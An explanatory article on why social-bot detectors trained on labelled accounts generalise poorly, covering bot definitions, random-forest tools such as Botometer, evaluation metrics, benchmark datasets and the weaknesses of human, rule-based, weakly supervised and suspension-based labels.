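# Why social-bot classifiers trained on labelled accounts may be unstable

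## How a bot classifier is trained and scored

A social bot is a social-media account run at least partly by software, which posts, follows, likes or replies. To other users, it may look like an ordinary account. Most research on social bots concerns Twitter (renamed X in 2023), largely because Twitter used to let outsiders download account data in bulk. The company removed accounts it considered inauthentic but kept its methods secret, so researchers and journalists who wanted to identify bots had to rely on detectors that academics built.

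Most social-bot detectors are supervised classifiers. Researchers label a set of accounts "bot" or "human" and run an algorithm that finds measurable differences between the two groups. They can then apply the resulting classifier to unlabelled accounts. Many classifiers sort more than 95% of accounts correctly when the test accounts come from the same dataset as the training accounts. But Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that most of the classifiers they tested did no better than guessing on a different dataset.

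### What counts as a bot

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a social bot. In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), Stefano Cresci attributes this partly to the mix of disciplines involved. Computer scientists tend to define bots by their activity and degree of automation, while social scientists tend to define them by their social or political effects.

Automation comes in degrees. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) counts only fully automated accounts as bots, while *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) counts any account that software at least partly controls. An account whose owner writes half the posts and leaves the rest to a script is a bot only under the second definition. Researchers call such accounts "cyborgs",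 but most datasets don't label them separately.

Gorwa and Guilbeault note in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) that the term "social bot" is often reserved for accounts that pose as human. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil require a social bot to be malicious as well as automated, and write that they have yet to see one credible example. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues define the term much more broadly in *Social Bots* (2017), as any wholly or partly automatic agent that communicates for a purpose in online media. Their definition includes Apple's Siri but excludes the programs that tidy up Wikipedia articles, because those don't communicate with anyone.

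Bots often belong to a botnet, a group of accounts that one operator creates and runs. A member of a botnet can look normal until someone compares it with the others, so Cresci's group looks for bots by comparing accounts with one another. But people also coordinate without any software, so coordinated accounts are not necessarily bots.

These choices affect which accounts a dataset includes. Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019), in *RTbust*, collected every Italian-language retweet from two weeks of June 2018 and found that the most prolific retweeters were harmless bots that did not try to pass as human. They removed these accounts and kept those averaging between 2 and 50 retweets a day. The Yang data-selection paper, by contrast, includes a dataset made up entirely of bots that openly declare themselves on botwiki.org. An account that posts computer-generated art all day would be an example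 of a bot in the botwiki dataset but would be missing from the *RTbust* one.

### From an account to a row of numbers

A bot classifier judges an account from a list of measured properties, called features. The Yang data-selection paper uses 20, all from the profile information that Twitter attached to every tweet. Eight are taken directly from the profile, such as the number of followers and whether the account has a verified badge. The other twelve are simple calculations from the profile information.

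A hypothetical account with the screen name "maria84620175" opened 10,000 hours ago (about fourteen months), has posted 12,000 tweets, has 50 followers and follows 2,000 others. Its row would include 1.2 tweets per hour, a follower-to-following ratio of 0.025, and 8 digits in the screen name. Another feature measures how ordinary the screen name looks, based on how often each pair of neighbouring characters occurs in two million real names, so random strings score low.

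A dataset of $n$ accounts is a set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the list of account $i$'s features and $y_i$ is its label, 1 for "bot" or 0 for "human". Training means finding a function that correctly predicts $y_i$ from $x_i$ as often as possible. The algorithm treats every label as correct, whether it came from a student, a hired crowdworker or a rule of thumb.

### Trees, forests and scores

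The simplest classifier relevant here is the decision tree, a series of yes/no conditions such as "fewer than 30 followers". The training algorithm tries every feature with every possible threshold and keeps the pair that best separates labelled bots from labelled humans. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups until the tree reaches a fixed depth. Each final group gets the label that most of its training accounts have.

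A common measure of how well a condition separates bots from humans is Gini impurity, which for two classes is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of bots in a group. If half of 100 training accounts are bots, the impurity is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, the maximum. A threshold at 30 followers puts 45 bots and 5 humans on the low side, and 5 bots and 45 humans on the high side. Each side has an impurity of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. If no other pair of feature and threshold does better, this condition goes at the top of the tree.

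The calculation doesn't depend on any assumption about how bots behave. If the 45 bots had been on the high side, the impurity would still have been 0.18, and the tree would have been just as good by this measure, with its predictions swapped.

A single deep tree tends to memorise quirks of its training accounts. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each of which trains on a random resample of the accounts and considers a random subset of features at each split. A new account's score is the fraction of trees that classify it as a bot, so if 63 out of 100 trees do, the score is 0.63. Averaging cancels out quirks that differ from tree to tree, but not those that run through the whole dataset, because every tree trains on them.

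The best-known forest of this kind is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. By 2016 it had received over a million requests (Davis, Varol and colleagues, *BotOrNot*, 2016). Anyone could look up a Twitter account and get a bot score, and researchers could submit thousands of accounts at a time. Early versions computed more than 1,000 features from an account's profile, tweets, timing and contacts, and fed them to a single forest. In the fourth version, one forest recognises humans and several others each specialise in one type of bot, and the forest with the most clear-cut answer supplies the final score (Yang, Varol and colleagues, *Social Bots*, 2023). A simpler version, BotometerLite, uses only profile information and can check 8.6 million accounts a day, compared with 43,200 for the full tool.

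Users of Botometer commonly read a score of 0.63 as a 63% chance that the account was a bot. It isn't one. It is a share of trees, and how it relates to a probability depends on how common bots are among the accounts in question. The Botometer team eventually changed the displayed scale to run from zero to five, and added a separate figure that uses Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{bot}\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})}{P(S\mid \text{bot})\,P(\text{bot})+P(S\mid \text{human})\,(1-P(\text{bot}))}$$

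Here $S$ is the score and $P(\text{bot})$ is the share of bots in the population, which the team set at 0.15. If a score is nine times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has a 0.9 probability of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots, and about 0.61 when 15% are.

Most studies sort accounts into bots and people by choosing a cut-off score and labelling every account above it a bot. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes 0.5 as the most common choice. *Gender dynamics on Twitter during the 2020 U.S. Democratic presidential primary* uses a different random-forest tool, BotHunter, with cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.8. An account that scored 0.55 on both tools would be labelled a bot in the pandemic study and a person in the election study. Lowering the cut-off catches more bots but also wrongly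 flags more people.

### Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and AUC

Researchers then compare the classifier's verdict on each account with that account's label. Each account falls into one of four groups: bots the classifier flagged (true positives, TP), bots it missed (false negatives, FN), humans it did not flag (true negatives, TN) and humans it flagged (false positives, FP). The usual measures combine these counts.

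- **Accuracy** is the share of all accounts with the right verdict, $\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision, $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ (how many flagged accounts are bots), and recall, $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ (how many bots the classifier flagged). It equals $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of the share of bots and the share of humans with the right verdict, $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$.

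On a dataset of 900 bots and 100 humans, a useless detector that labels every account a bot has a TP of 900 and an FP of 100, and the other two counts are zero. Accuracy and precision are both 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1,800/1,900, or about 0.95. Balanced accuracy is $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$, the same as a coin toss. Accuracy and F1 alone would make the detector look excellent. F1 is high here because it ignores true negatives. Hays and colleagues report balanced accuracy for a similar reason, since accuracy and F1 both shift with the mix of bots and humans and so are hard to compare across datasets.

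The fourth measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is computed from the raw scores, without a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, with ties counting half. If three bots score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two humans score 0.5 and 0.2, the bot scores higher in five of the six bot–human pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier scores humans above bots more often than not, and reversing its scores would improve it.

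AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so a classifier can rank accounts well and still mislabel many of them. The Yang data-selection paper found that the cut-off with the best F1 was 0.48 when the test accounts came from the training datasets and 0.32 when they came from elsewhere. A user who kept the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have missed many of the bots from elsewhere.

All four measures treat the labels as the truth. A classifier that faithfully reproduces its labellers' mistakes gets full marks for doing so.

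### Two kinds of test

Researchers normally test a classifier on accounts held back from training. They train it on a random 80% of the accounts in the dataset and test it on the remaining 20%. In five-fold cross-validation they do this five times, so that each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Testing on accounts that were not used in training guards against high scores that come only from memorisation.

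The same team collected the held-out test accounts and the training accounts, in the same months and by the same method, and labelled them by the same rules. If all the bots came from one spam campaign and all the humans from one city, a classifier could pass the test by recognising the campaign or the city, and its score would not reveal the problem.

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one or more datasets and test it on another, usually one that different people gathered for a different purpose. This is much closer to real use, since a researcher who runs Botometer on election tweets is applying it to accounts that were not in any training set. The test is also harsher, and its results are harder to interpret because the datasets may define "bot" differently. A poor result can mean that the classifier learned the wrong thing, that the datasets' labels contradict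 each other, or both.

### The main benchmark datasets

A handful of published datasets do most of the work in this field. The year is in each name.

| Dataset | Bots | Humans | Bot share | Where the accounts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 22,223 | 19,276 | 54% | Bots that decoy accounts attracted, plus ordinary users |
| cresci-2015 | 3,351 | 1,950 | 63% | Fake followers from online sellers; mostly Italian volunteers and political tweeters |
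| cresci-2017 | 10,894 | 3,474 | 76% | Several spam campaigns and the 2015 fake followers; people who answered a question on Twitter |
| gilani-2017 | 1,090 | 1,394 | 44% | Twitter's live stream |
| midterm-2018 | 42,446 | 8,092 | 84% | Tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections |
| cresci-stock-2018 | 7,102 | 6,174 | 53% | Tweets that mention stock-market symbols |
| cresci-rtbust-2019 | 353 | 340 | 51% | Italian retweets from June 2018 |
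| TwiBot-20 | 6,589 | 5,237 | 56% | Network around well-known users |
| TwiBot-22 | 139,943 | 860,057 | 14% | Network around an AI conference's account |

A detector that gives every account the same label can still have high accuracy if the dataset is mostly bots or mostly humans. Calling every account a bot gets an accuracy of 0.84 on midterm-2018, and calling every account human gets 0.86 on TwiBot-22.

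The counts come from Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, except for caverlee-2011, where they come from Hays and colleagues. Other papers give different numbers. For cresci-2017, the bot groups in the original paper, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, add up to 10,924. The Yang data-selection paper has only 7,049 bots and 2,764 humans, and notes that its counts may fall short of the originals because some accounts had already been suspended when its team collected the data. Two papers that report results on cresci-2017 may therefore not have used the same accounts. For gilani-2017, Hays and colleagues obtained a fuller version from its creators, with 1,492 bots and 1,939 humans. The largest difference is in the stock dataset, where Cresci et al. (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, classed 18,509 of 25,957 accounts as bots, while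 the published benchmark has 7,102 bots.

Researchers still train on old collections of labelled accounts. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, trained their detectors on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) uses 14 datasets from the Bot Repository, Indiana University's public archive, and only one newer set, which contains bots driven by language models. Replacing the older collections has become harder since 2023, when X ended free access to its data.

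### What researchers do with the scores

An unstable bot classifier can harm other research because researchers use these tools as a first step, either to remove bots and study people or to measure what bots do. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite a Pew Research Center study that found automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites, and an estimate that bots posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* uses BotometerLite to estimate how automated its superspreaders are.

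Shao and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, used Botometer to study misinformation. According to Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, they classed 6% of the accounts that had shared a low-credibility article as bots, and found that these accounts had posted 31% of the tweets carrying such articles. That is a striking finding if the accounts are bots, but if many of them belong to people who tweet a great deal about politics, it means instead that a few very active users spread much of this content.

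Gallwitz and Kreil think this has happened throughout the field, and that studies relying on Botometer have measured its false positives. Even if that claim is too strong, a bot filter's errors can bias a study. Random errors mostly add noise, but errors concentrated on one kind of person, such as the heaviest tweeters, remove those people from the study. A researcher who has only the scores can't tell which sort of error the filter makes. Yang and colleagues recommend in their handbook chapter that researchers label a batch of accounts from their own topic and train on those. Where that isn't feasible, they suggest comparing whole distributions of scores between groups, or repeating the analysis at several cut-offs. Repeating the analysis shows whether a result depends on the cut-off, but not whether the scores distinguish bots from people among the accounts being studied.

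## Labels assigned by people and by rules

Labelling a batch of one's own accounts, as the Botometer team advises, is difficult because nobody outside the platform can look up who or what runs an account. Researchers have to rely on visible evidence, such as a volunteer's impression of the profile or a shop having sold the account as a follower. For most datasets, the researchers or hired crowdworkers looked at each account and decided whether it was a bot. Hays and colleagues point out that this works only if people are very good at the task, and that there is no robust evidence of this in the datasets or the wider literature. They still use the labels as ground truth because they know of no better method.

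### What annotators do and how often they agree

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) describe in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* how they made the dataset now known as varol-icwsm. The team and four volunteers labelled 3,000 English-language Twitter accounts. The annotators saw examples of bots and humans but had no precise rules. They looked at an account's profile, its posts and retweets, and its exchanges with other users, and chose "human", "bot" or "undecided". On average they spent 33 seconds on an account they called human and 37 seconds on one they called a bot.

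The team then discarded the undecided accounts, and other teams discard accounts on which their annotators disagree. This makes the labels cleaner but the dataset less representative of Twitter, because it leaves out the accounts that people find hard to judge, many of which are probably half-automated.

Some of the 3,000 accounts went to more than one annotator, and pairs of annotators gave the same answer 75% of the time. Part of that is luck, because two people who both say "human" most of the time will often agree without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

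$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of accounts on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Varol and colleagues report a kappa of 0.41, which implies that chance would have produced about 58% agreement.

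The rate of agreement between annotators sets a lower limit on their error rates, but no upper limit. When one annotator says "bot" and another says "human", one of them is wrong. If all the disagreements in varol-icwsm were of this kind, the two error rates in a typical pair would add up to at least 25%, an average of at least 12.5% each. The rates could be higher, because the annotators could have made the same mistake on any number of the accounts where they agreed.

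A written rule can make labellers agree more without making them more accurate. *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra, 2019) studied accounts that spread religious hatred on Arabic Twitter. Two members of the team, both native speakers, scored accounts from 0 to 5 for how bot-like they were, spending about 15 minutes on each. They used a checklist that included a very small or very large number of followers, a recently opened account and a long handle of jumbled letters and numbers. On 30 accounts they both scored, they reached a weighted kappa of 0.86, a measure of agreement that penalises large gaps between scores more than small ones. They then split the 450 accounts in the dataset between them. Two careful people using the same checklist will mostly agree on which accounts fit it, and their kappa would be just as high if the checklist described busy humans instead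 of bots.

### The crowdworker experiment on cresci-2017

Measuring accuracy requires accounts whose status is already known. Cresci and colleagues believed they had such accounts in the cresci-2017 collection, and asked crowdworkers to label them again. They offered 10 US cents for every five accounts. Workers had to be Twitter users and answer more than 70% of a set of test questions correctly. The test questions used old-fashioned spambots, genuine accounts and accounts that had disappeared, so passing showed that a worker could recognise the older sort of bot. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its label. In total, 247 workers from 42 countries gave 13,284 answers, at a cost of $410.

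| Accounts | Number | Majority verdict correct | Share correct | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 | 91% | 0.007 |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 328 | 24% | 0.186 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 1,267 | 92% | 0.410 |

The traditional spambots posted job offers over and over. The social spambots had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers, and posted quotations and songs between their promotional tweets. One group retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome, another promoted a phone app and a third advertised products on Amazon. The workers identified 51% of the Amazon group and only 8% of the Rome group.

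If a team had trained a detector on the crowd's labels for the social spambots and the genuine accounts, 110 of the 438 accounts labelled as bots would have been people. Of the 2,332 accounts labelled as human, 1,065 (46%) would have been bots.

Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was only 0.007 for traditional spambots, although accuracy was 91%. This is probably because every account in the group belongs to the same class, not because the workers rarely agreed, as Cresci and colleagues conclude. If each worker independently calls 82% of these accounts spambots, a majority of three is right about 91% of the time and any two workers agree about 70% of the time. Kappa is still zero, because workers who gave that answer 82% of the time without looking at the accounts would agree just as often. A kappa near zero therefore means that the workers' mistakes were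 not concentrated on particular accounts. Majority voting corrects many mistakes of this kind, and here it would have halved the error rate from 18% to 9%.

Majority voting reduces accuracy when most workers are wrong about an account. If each worker recognises a given kind of bot 30% of the time, a majority of three recognises it only about 22% of the time. Adding more crowdworkers would therefore not have helped identify the Rome botnet.

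The researchers supplied the "correct" answers in this experiment. They labelled the social spambots by comparing the timelines of many accounts at once, and certified 991 of the candidate's retweeters, about half, as bots. These accounts retweeted every new tweet from the candidate within minutes, which a worker looking at one profile at a time could not notice. The researchers had much better evidence than the crowd, so the crowd was probably wrong. But the evidence shows coordination, and the researchers judged that it also meant automation. The 24% therefore measures how far the crowd's labels differ from the researchers'.

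### Suspecting the other side

Annotators' opinions may also affect their labels. Hays and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to judge accounts they disagreed with to be bots. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) describes one such experiment, in which participants had to tell openly partisan bots from human Twitter users. It also describes a related study in which users were more likely to follow, retweet and reply to bots that seemed to share their politics. *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Bots and Online Political Communication* (2024) cites work showing that people are less likely to examine an account that shares their stance. An annotator with these habits would label too many opponents as bots and miss too many bots that share their views.

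Outside academia, the word "bot" has become an insult. Assenmacher and colleagues quote research on partisan commenters who used it to belittle right-wing users, with little regard for its technical meaning.

Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, used logs of 1.18 million checks that the public made on Botometer between 2020 and 2023 to study whom people privately suspect of being bots. Terms related to politics, cryptocurrency, promotion and similar topics were 1.8 to 12.9 times as common among checked accounts as among Twitter accounts in general. Terms related to music and sports fans were much rarer among checked accounts, although fan accounts post repetitively and in bulk. Of the checked accounts, 9.6% had a default handle ending in a string of digits, which is popularly seen as a sign of a bot, compared with 8.8% of the comparison group. The typical checked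 account was also older, at 1,418 days compared with 728.

This fits the idea that suspicion follows what an account argues for more than how automated it looks. Elmas notes another explanation, which is that English-speaking Botometer users simply run into political accounts more often than Korean pop fans. Suspicion is not pure prejudice either. Twitter later suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts overall. (Suspension is itself a doubtful sign of automation.)

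The evidence that political bias has affected benchmark labels is indirect, because the people in these studies were not labelling a dataset, and a paid annotator with a guideline has less reason to discredit political opponents. Any such bias matters most in datasets about elections, where annotators see an account's politics in nearly every tweet.

### Labels from a rule

Some teams label accounts by how they were collected instead of judging their profiles. One method uses a honeypot, a decoy account set up to attract bots. Researchers label any account that contacts the decoy a bot, on the reasoning that ordinary people have no cause to contact it. About 15,000 bots in Botometer's original training data came from honeypots, and Varol and colleagues describe those accounts as manually verified as well. Honeypots find bots that contact strangers indiscriminately, but they miss a bot that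 only retweets one politician and can mislabel a person who follows everybody.

Buying bots is a more direct way to get labelled accounts. Cresci and colleagues bought the fake followers in cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 from three websites in April 2013 and labelled them on that basis. There is little doubt that the accounts were for hire, but they represent one cheap product, sold only to raise customers' follower counts.

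Bots that declare themselves, like those on botwiki.org, have the most reliable labels because their operators have admitted the automation. Such a list therefore excludes bots that try to deceive people.

Rules for assigning the "human" label tend to select for some form of respectable behaviour. The humans in cresci-2017 are Twitter users who replied to a simple question from the researchers, who checked each reply by hand. The human class therefore leaves out people who ignore messages from strangers. (A language model could easily answer the question today, so the same test would now be much weaker evidence that an account is human.) The yang-2013 dataset came from crawling Twitter for accounts that posted links that appeared on public blacklists. An account from the same crawl that had not posted a malicious link was labelled genuine, whether or not software ran it.

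The celebrity-2019 dataset counts celebrities as humans, and TwiBot-20 automatically labels verified accounts as human. But a press office with scheduling software can run a celebrity's account. Hays and colleagues add that the account of a company or university may not fit either label, "human" or "bot".

In *Karma Chameleons*, a master's thesis on Reddit, Floam (2025) built separate "human" datasets from verified users and from members of forums about places, universities and hobbies. Someone who posts in a university forum is probably a person, but a classifier trained on such accounts may learn what students talk about instead of what distinguishes people from bots.

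Each of these rules produces only one of the two classes. The other class has to come from somewhere else, often from a different year, country or topic, so a classifier can easily tell the classes apart by those differences.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. In a dataset of 500 bots and 500 people, 100 wrong labels would be an error rate of 10%.

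Suppose first that tired annotators mislabelled 100 of the 1,000 accounts at random. A detector that classified every account correctly would disagree with those 100 labels and score 0.90. On average, no detector can score higher on new accounts from this dataset, because nothing about an account predicts whether its label is wrong. The errors harm training only a little, because about 90% of the accounts in each final group of a decision tree still have the right label, so the majority label is still right.

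Now suppose 100 of the 500 people tweet more than 50 times a day by hand, but the annotators believe nobody does and label all 100 as bots. The perfect detector again scores 0.90, while a detector that has also learned the annotators' mistaken rule scores 1.00. The benchmark therefore favours the worse detector, and so would held-out accounts labelled the same way.

The share of people the mistaken rule wrongly flags also varies between datasets. It flags 20% of the people in this dataset, but might flag 60% of the people in a dataset of political enthusiasts, because more of them tweet that much. A classifier can therefore score perfectly on the dataset it was trained on and fail on another, even if the bots in both are identical.

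Real datasets contain both random and systematic labelling errors. The crowdworkers' errors on the job-offer accounts look random, but their errors on the Rome botnet were systematic, since they missed 92% of it. Readers can't tell from a high benchmark score which kind of error a detector has learned from.

### Weak supervision in TwiBot-22 and MisBot

Large datasets use weak supervision because people cannot inspect a million accounts by hand. In weak supervision, a model combines labels from many imperfect sources, which may be rules, such as "verified accounts are human", or classifiers trained on a smaller set. If the sources make independent mistakes, combining them removes many of the errors, for the same reason that voting helped with the job-offer spambots. But mistakes that all the sources share remain in the combined labels.

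For TwiBot-22, which has a million accounts, the team first assigned 1,000 accounts to five annotators each. The annotators came from a pool of 17 researchers in the team's own group, all active Twitter users who had run experiments on the earlier TwiBot-20. They answered "human", "bot" or "not sure", and the majority answer became the label. The team then used these labels to guide a mixture of rules and classifiers that labelled the whole dataset. Experts therefore directly judged one account in a thousand, and the quality of the other labels depends on how well the automatic stage extends those judgements.

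The team also checked label quality by drawing 500 accounts from TwiBot-20 and 500 from TwiBot-22 and giving each to three of six researchers who knew the field. The researchers rated their accounts on a five-step scale from "definitely bot" to "definitely human", and the team compared the ratings with the labels. Such a check can catch careless labels and compare the two datasets fairly, but it can't catch mistakes that the experts would also make, such as those caused by bots that look human when viewed individually.

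*How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduces MisBot, a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo built in a similar way but with far more human labelling. Wan and colleagues recruited 315 people to label 100,000 random accounts, with three people labelling each account. Every annotator read a guideline and received 20 control accounts that were obviously bots or obviously genuine. The 300 annotators who labelled more than 80% of the control accounts correctly averaged 93.75%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.43. If the annotators said "bot" about as often as the final labels do among active accounts (37% of the time), two annotators labelling the same account agreed roughly 73% of the time, much the same as in varol-icwsm.

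The two figures don't conflict because they cover different kinds of accounts. The 93.75% shows that annotators could recognise easy cases, though it includes only people who had already passed the 80% mark. The kappa measures agreement on ordinary accounts, many of which are hard to label. The annotators' accuracy on those accounts is unknown because there were no verified labels to check against.

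The guideline's criteria also included repeated posts and posts marked as automatic, which are signs of software. Other criteria covered accounts on which more than 40% of posts were advertising, devoted fans who posted mostly about one star, accounts that spread unverified negative news, and accounts with unlawful content. An enthusiastic teenager could meet the fan criterion without using any software. The guideline included such fans on the grounds that stars buy most of these accounts. In the Botometer logs, fans were among the least suspected users, so the same behaviour can lead to opposite labels depending on who is judging. Annotators who were still unsure were supposed to trust their first impression.

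Wan and colleagues kept the 48,536 active accounts and trained 11 detectors on the crowd's labels. They then averaged the calibrated outputs of the four detectors with over 80% accuracy. The combination matched the crowd's label on 85% of held-out accounts. It flagged 76% of the accounts that the crowd had labelled as bots, and 83% of the accounts it flagged had that label. The team used it to label 411,635 accounts, and it classified 65,749 of them as bots.

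As a final check, one human expert judged 50 accounts that the system had labelled bots and 50 that it had labelled genuine. Cohen's kappa between the expert and the system was 0.74. Chance agreement was 0.5 because the sample was split evenly, so the expert must have agreed with the system on 87 of the 100 accounts. That is decent agreement, but only one person did the check, and it covered 100 of more than 400,000 accounts.

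### Circular labels

A label is circular when it comes from an older detector and is then used to train or test a new one. For example, a team might label every account that Botometer scores above 0.5 as a bot, train and test a new classifier on those labels, and report 97% accuracy. That figure would measure how often the new classifier matches Botometer's labels, including the wrong ones.

The MisBot labels come close to this, because a detector trained on the full dataset learns to reproduce the output of four earlier detectors, and its test score measures how well it does so. The crowd's judgement affects the labels only through what those four models learned from it. Wan and colleagues warn that the crowdsourced data may contain social biases and spurious correlations, and recommend using their models only for a first screening.

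Older detectors can also influence the labels that people assign. Varol and colleagues chose their 3,000 accounts with a classifier trained on the honeypot data, taking 300 from each tenth of its score range. The annotators then agreed with that classifier 79% of the time (kappa 0.5), more often than they agreed with one another. Varol and colleagues take this as a reason for confidence in both the annotators and the classifier. It could also mean that both relied on the same surface signs, such as a stock profile photo. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

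In the Arabic study, older tools probably influenced the labels at an earlier stage, by shaping the labellers' checklist. Before writing it, the two labellers drew on earlier research and studied the 50 accounts with the highest Botometer scores, along with accounts flagged by Botcheck.me, a tool for finding English-language propaganda bots. The first item on the list was never replying to or interacting with other accounts. When Albadi and colleagues trained a model on the content and posting habits of the labelled accounts, its most informative feature was the share of tweets that were replies. Bots and people may really differ in how often they reply, but the feature would have been informative either way, because the labellers had used replies to assign the scores.

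The labels differed considerably from Botometer's, though, with a rank correlation of only 0.43 between the two sets of scores. For example, the labellers disagreed with Botometer about people whose accounts used an app to post prayers or verses from the Quran. Careful inspection can therefore remove some of an older tool's influence on a labeller, provided that the labeller has a reason to doubt the tool.

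### Getting by with fewer labels

If good labels are hard to get, one response is to use fewer of them. *FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, 2026) learns mostly from unlabelled accounts. It cuts each account's history into two to ten consecutive pieces, with more pieces for more active accounts, and trains a neural network to give similar representations to pieces from the same account and different ones to pieces from different accounts. This stage needs no labels because the account each piece came from is already known. A simple classifier then learns from a small labelled sample which kinds of behaviour go with the label "bot".

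FISSION was tested on Wikipedia sockpuppets, the extra accounts of people who pretend to be several users, and on cresci-2015. On 161,604 active Wikipedia accounts, it reached 94.6% accuracy with labels for 1% of the training accounts (1,293 of them). That was 6.1 points better than the same kind of classifier without the pretraining, and 0.7 points worse than FISSION with all the labels. On cresci-2015, 1% of the training accounts was 41 accounts, and FISSION beat the classifier without pretraining by 2.8 points. With 206 labelled accounts, it came within one point of its full-label accuracy of about 99%.

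Savings of this size could make better labels practical. The Arabic study needed 15 minutes per account. At that rate, one expert could label 206 accounts in about 52 hours, or a week and a half of work.

However, the method needs accounts with some history. Pretraining used only Twitter accounts with at least 20 posts and Wikipedia accounts with at least 10 edits. Almost three-quarters of the accounts in the full Wikipedia dataset had made a single edit, and the team had to use a simpler substitute model for these. Cresci-2015 is also a very easy test. In the released data, the median human account has 864 posts and the median bot has 23, and a simple classifier trained on the raw features and all the labels reaches 98.8%.

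The team trained and tested FISSION within each dataset, using that dataset's own labels. FISSION reduces the number of labels a detector needs, but it does not change what those labels mean. If annotators label every heavy tweeter a bot, a classifier that needs few labels may learn that mistake from only 41 of them.

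## Platform bans used as bot labels

Annotators have to guess from a profile what runs an account, but the platform has better evidence. According to *The Role of Suspended Accounts in Political Discussion on Social Media* (Majó-Vázquez et al., 2021), Twitter's stated grounds for suspension include automated sign-up and several accounts sharing one internet or email address, which annotators can't see. Some researchers therefore collect accounts, check later which ones the platform has banned, and label those as bots. *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots* (Reubold, Escher et al., 2022) reports that researchers often treat suspended accounts as bots.

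A team that labels accounts as bots because the platform banned them is assuming that the platform bans only bots. If the team also labels the remaining accounts "human", it has to assume that the platform bans every bot, and does so before the team checks.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 bots and 900 people, and the platform bans 40 of the bots and 20 of the people. The "bot" class then has 60 accounts, of which 40 (67%) are bots. The "human" class has 940 accounts, including the 60 bots that the platform missed. The labels are right for 92% of all accounts but wrong for 60% of the bots. A perfect detector would flag all 100 bots, but only 40 of them would have a "bot" label, so its measured precision would be 0.40 and its F1 0.50. A classifier that predicted the platform's bans exactly would score 1.00 on both.

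The 67% also depends on how common bots are. The platform in this example bans 40% of bots and about 2% of people. At the same rates, about 95% of the accounts labelled "bot" would be bots in a dataset of 500 bots and 500 people, but only 15% would be in a dataset of 10 bots and 990 people. Ban-based labels that are reliable in one dataset may therefore not be reliable in another.

### People whom platforms ban

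Platforms ban people for many reasons unrelated to automation. Beskow and Carley (2020), in *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13*, list violent and racist posts alongside unauthorised automation as grounds for bans. If a banned person opens a replacement account and it is banned too, a dataset that labels banned accounts as bots would count that person as two bots.

Even a ban for spam doesn't imply automation. Twitter permanently suspended the news account Politics for All and its affiliated accounts under its rules on "platform manipulation and spam", according to The Week's *Why Politics for All was banned from Twitter*. The violations Twitter listed included running accounts with overlapping personas and posting duplicate content, both of which a person can do by hand. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (Overdorf and Schwartz, 2020) quotes a 2020 blog post in which Twitter called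 an account's overall behaviour more important than whether it was automated. A company with that policy is not trying to separate automated accounts from human-run ones, as a bot label is supposed to do.

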